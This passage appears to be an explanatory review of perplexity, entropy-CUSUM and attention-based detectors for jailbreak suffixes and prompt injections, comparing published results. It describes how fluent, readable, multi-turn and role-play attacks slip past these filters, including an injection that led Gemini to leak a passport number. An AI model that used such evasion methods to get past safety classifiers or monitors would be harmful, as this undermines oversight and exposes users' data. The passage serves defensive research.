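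For other languages the outcome is harder to predict. GPT-2 was trained mainly on English web pages and splits many other scripts into fragments of characters. Some fragments will be surprising, but others will be easy to predict from the one before, which would interrupt a run of surprising tokens. The attack hypothesis adds uncertainty because the first version of the paper assumes that an optimizer draws from tokens made of ASCII characters (basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks). Under that definition, a Chinese or Arabic token would have zero probability under the attack hypothesis, so the detector could never flag it, even in a real attack. The formula nevertheless assigns every token the same probability, 1/N, so a program that follows the formula could flag a harmless Arabic sentence.

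## Does it work against fluent attacks?

The method almost certainly misses fluent attacks, because they read naturally and so have low perplexity. Hu and colleagues tested only GCG suffixes, so this prediction is based on the span rule. A token supports flagging only if its surprisal exceeds θ, which is about 9.8 nats at the default settings with 50,000 printable tokens. If a suffix reads like slightly odd prose and averages 5 nats per token, each token counts an average of 4.8 nats against flagging. The total deficit grows with length, from 96 nats for 20 tokens to 192 nats for 40.

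A different λ doesn't help, because the switching penalty can only add to the cost of flagging the suffix. The deficit remains even at λ = 0. A lower μ does reduce θ, but the lowest value that Hu and colleagues tried was −5:

| μ | θ (nats) | Surplus per token of a 5-nat suffix | Perplexity above which the method flags a whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (default) | 9.8 | −4.8 | 18,000 |
| −5 (lowest tried) | 5.8 | −0.8 | 340 |
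| −6.6 | 4.2 | +0.8 | 68 |

The suffix tokens support flagging only in the last row, where a suffix of 26 tokens would outweigh a switching penalty of 20. But the method would also flag every harmless prompt with a perplexity above 68, since flagging a whole prompt creates no borders to penalize. That threshold is not far above GPT-2's perplexity of 29 on Wikipedia articles. A smaller assumed N lowers θ in the same way and has the same side effect.

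Hu and colleagues list two main assumptions of the method, that attack tokens have high perplexity and that they appear in sequence. They write that the method may need to change if attackers generate prompts differently.

### Early doubts that attackers could manage it

In 2023 it was unclear whether an optimizer could produce fluent adversarial text. Jain and colleagues added a low-perplexity term to GCG's objective and varied its weight. As the weight increased, the attack soon succeeded less often than harmful requests with no suffix. At the highest weight before that point, the suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed filter. Shorter suffixes passed more often, though the windowed filter still stopped about two thirds of them. Jain and colleagues attributed the result to the weakness of existing text optimizers and left open whether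 better ones would follow. Later attacks achieved both low perplexity and high success rates.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) dispute the earlier conclusion in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They tested a filter based on a bigram model, which estimates a token's probability from the token before it, using counts from a trillion tokens of text. The filter rejects a prompt if any eight-token window is too improbable, with a threshold that lets 99.9% of real text through. It stopped most unmodified attacks from GCG and the other gibberish-producing method they studied. When they adapted the attacks to the filter, the average success rate over ten models was only slightly lower than with no filter, at 82% instead of 89% for the strongest attack and 24% instead of 28% for GCG.

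A bigram model has much less context than GPT-2, so text that passes this filter could still have high perplexity under a better model. Boreiko and colleagues report that their approach also works with a language model's perplexity in place of the bigram score. Their result suggests that an attack can work without being good prose, as long as its score stays below a threshold that the defender has set high enough to let ordinary users' prompts through.

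### A benchmark with matched perplexity

The most thorough test of detectors on fluent suffixes is by Mohammed Alshaalan and Miguel Rodrigues, in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. They collected 200 attack prompts from GCG and 812 from four newer attacks (AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, BEAST and AutoDAN-HGA), most of which aim for natural-looking text. They then selected 1,012 harmless prompts, half from a multilingual question set and half from an instruction collection, with perplexities matching those of three of the newer attacks. They computed the scores with six open chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

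Their own detector uses next-token entropy, which is the surprisal that the model expects on average before it sees the next token:

entropy = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is high where many continuations are plausible. Alshaalan and Rodrigues reason that at these positions an optimizer has the most freedom to choose tokens without losing fluency. An adversarial suffix should therefore raise entropy for a sustained stretch, even if no single token stands out.

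To detect a sustained rise, they use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total W that starts at zero:

Wₜ = the larger of 0 and Wₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k

Here xₜ is the latest observation and k is a reference value. Observations above k increase the total and observations below k reduce it, but never below zero. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. The effect of a brief spike shrinks as later observations reduce the total, while many small increases add up.

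In the entropy detector, xₜ measures how far a token's entropy is above the typical level in the system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions that come before the user's message. The reference value k is zero. After an alarm, the detector uses the last position where the total was zero to estimate where the suffix begins.

Whole-prompt perplexity scored an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance. The result is near chance by construction, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the perplexities. The comparison between the other two detectors is more informative:

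| Scoring model | Best windowed filter, F1 | Entropy detector, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flags every prompt would get an F1 of 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. On Llama-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts that the entropy detector flagged were attacks. Together with its F1 of 0.82, this implies that it caught roughly 85% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were unusually difficult, but few services could block users at close to that rate.

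The entropy detector more often raised its alarm in the right place. On Llama-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks, and every alarm on those prompts came inside the suffix. The other 20.5% were harmless. For the windowed filters, only 17% to 46% of flagged prompts had alarms in the suffix alone. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts windows that straddle the start of the suffix separately. The test doesn't check whether a detector finds both ends of the suffix, so these percentages aren't comparable with the IoU scores of Hu and colleagues.

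The entropy detector's advantage in F1 depends on having examples of the attack. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one attack family and tested on that family, the entropy detector averaged 0.45 to 0.49 and the best windowed filter 0.47 to 0.51, so the entropy detector no longer had a lead. Both scores are lower partly because these tests contained far more harmless prompts than attacks. The entropy detector held up better when they chose harmless prompts with higher perplexity. At three times the original perplexity, its average F1 over the six models was 0.82, while the best windowed filters fell from 0.77 to 0.74.

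A detector with this many false alarms can still save computing time by selecting which prompts a slower classifier checks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used theirs as a gate for LLaMA Guard, a language-model safety classifier from Meta that took about half a second per prompt. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, the gate avoided 22% of calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and 17% of calls to the second when set for the best F1. A stricter setting avoided 42% and 34% with almost the same F1, compared with 18% and 14% for the best windowed gates. With the first version, the stricter gate lowered recall from 0.85 to 0.82, or about 20 more missed attacks out of 724. They chose these settings on the same stream they used to measure the savings, so the savings may be smaller on new traffic.

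### The span rule as a CUSUM test

Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite Hu and colleagues without testing their detector, but the two methods are closely related. With surprisal as the observation and θ as the reference value, the running total becomes

Sₜ = the larger of 0 and Sₜ₋₁ + surprisalₜ − θ

This total equals the largest surplus of any span ending at token t, or zero if every such span has a deficit. The token-level method flags a suffix when the total at the last token exceeds λ, and a passage in the middle of a prompt when the total exceeds 2λ.

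The span rule is therefore a CUSUM test on surprisal with a fixed reference value. The main practical difference is that a CUSUM test can raise an alarm while the prompt is still arriving, but the token-level method needs the complete prompt.

A CUSUM test works only if observations average below the reference value in ordinary text and above it once an attack begins. GCG suffixes can meet this condition with θ at 9.8, but a fluent suffix at 5 nats per token can't, so the total keeps returning to zero.

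*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports a similar failure with a different signal. Its CUSUM monitor accumulated harmfulness scores over the turns of a conversation, but the attacks split a harmful request into turns that each looked harmless. The monitor caught 306 of 2,526 successful jailbreaks (12%) and raised false alarms in 15% of the other conversations.

One experiment by Alshaalan and Rodrigues helps to separate the value of accumulating evidence from the choice of reference value. On Llama-2-7B, they compared CUSUM with a threshold on the highest single token, using both surprisal and entropy:

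| Detector | F1 with surprisal | F1 with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.699 |

F1 rose by 12 to 14 points when the detector accumulated evidence, and surprisal worked better than entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues preferred entropy for their main detector because the system prompt supplies a natural baseline for it. GCG prompts alone can't explain surprisal's F1 of 0.874, which requires a recall of at least 78% even with no false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 200 GCG prompts, it must also have caught at least 72% of the other 812.

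This supports combining neighboring surprisals, as Hu and colleagues do, but not their assumption that attack tokens are uniformly random. That assumption puts θ far above the level of fluent text. Lowering θ might let the token-level method detect some fluent suffixes, but the tests of the entropy detector suggest that false alarms would be a serious problem. Hu and colleagues would also have to retune λ, because each fluent token contributes much less evidence than a GCG token.

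### Readable injections and handwritten jailbreaks

In Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, perplexity filters also caught most gibberish attacks hidden in emails but did poorly against readable ones. In a later test on Gemini 2.0, attackers tried to make the model leak a user's passport number, and two of the three attack methods wrote their instructions in natural language. The researchers filtered text retrieved from a calendar, using a perplexity threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. The most successful attack still worked more than 90% of the time.

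Training the model may also reduce the need for a filter against gibberish. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of injected instructions and then attacked it without any external filter. The gibberish attack succeeded 4% of the time in the email test and never in the calendar test, compared with 75% and 99% on Gemini 2.0. The strongest readable attack still succeeded 54% of the time in the email test and 95% in the calendar test. A perplexity filter would add little protection, because the attacks that still work are mostly the ones it misses.

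Handwritten jailbreaks often contain no suffix. For example, they may ask the model to play a character without rules, so the harmful request is part of the story. Pratap and colleagues ran a perplexity detector with a ten-token sliding window on 100 such prompts, most of them from public sources. Across six models and five thresholds, the detector flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, although 346 of them were successful jailbreaks. The prompts had perplexities at or below those of harmless text, so a lower threshold would mostly have added false alarms.

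The 3,000 records reuse the same 100 prompts, so they are not independent evidence. The paper also counts 803 records as filtered by a "token-ratio heuristic" even though no score crossed a threshold, which makes the claim that the detector flagged nothing harder to interpret. But the main result agrees with Alon and Kamfonas's, whose classifier also missed handwritten jailbreaks.

### Learning to recognize injected instructions

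A detector can label individual tokens without relying on surprisal. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, propose Rennervate, which looks for instructions that an outsider has planted in retrieved text. While the target model writes its response, a trained detector scores how likely each retrieved token is to belong to an injected instruction. It bases these scores on the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one.

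Rennervate then averages each score with those of neighboring tokens. It reports an attack only if the longest run of flagged tokens exceeds a set length, and it can delete the flagged tokens so that the model can finish the user's task. Like the switching penalty, the averaging and the minimum length discourage alarms over isolated tokens. But even a perfectly fluent instruction can receive a high score if it changes how the model processes the text.

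Zhong and colleagues report that Rennervate outperformed 15 other defenses across five language models and six datasets, and that it withstood attackers who adapted to it. They didn't design it for suffixes in a user's own request, so these results can't be compared directly with those of Hu and colleagues. Rennervate also needs access to the target model's internals and a large set of labeled attacks, so Zhong and colleagues built a dataset of 100,000 injections. The token-level method needs no training and can use a small separate model. Handwritten jailbreaks remain a problem for both kinds of token labeling when the whole prompt is the attack, because there is no separate passage to mark or remove.
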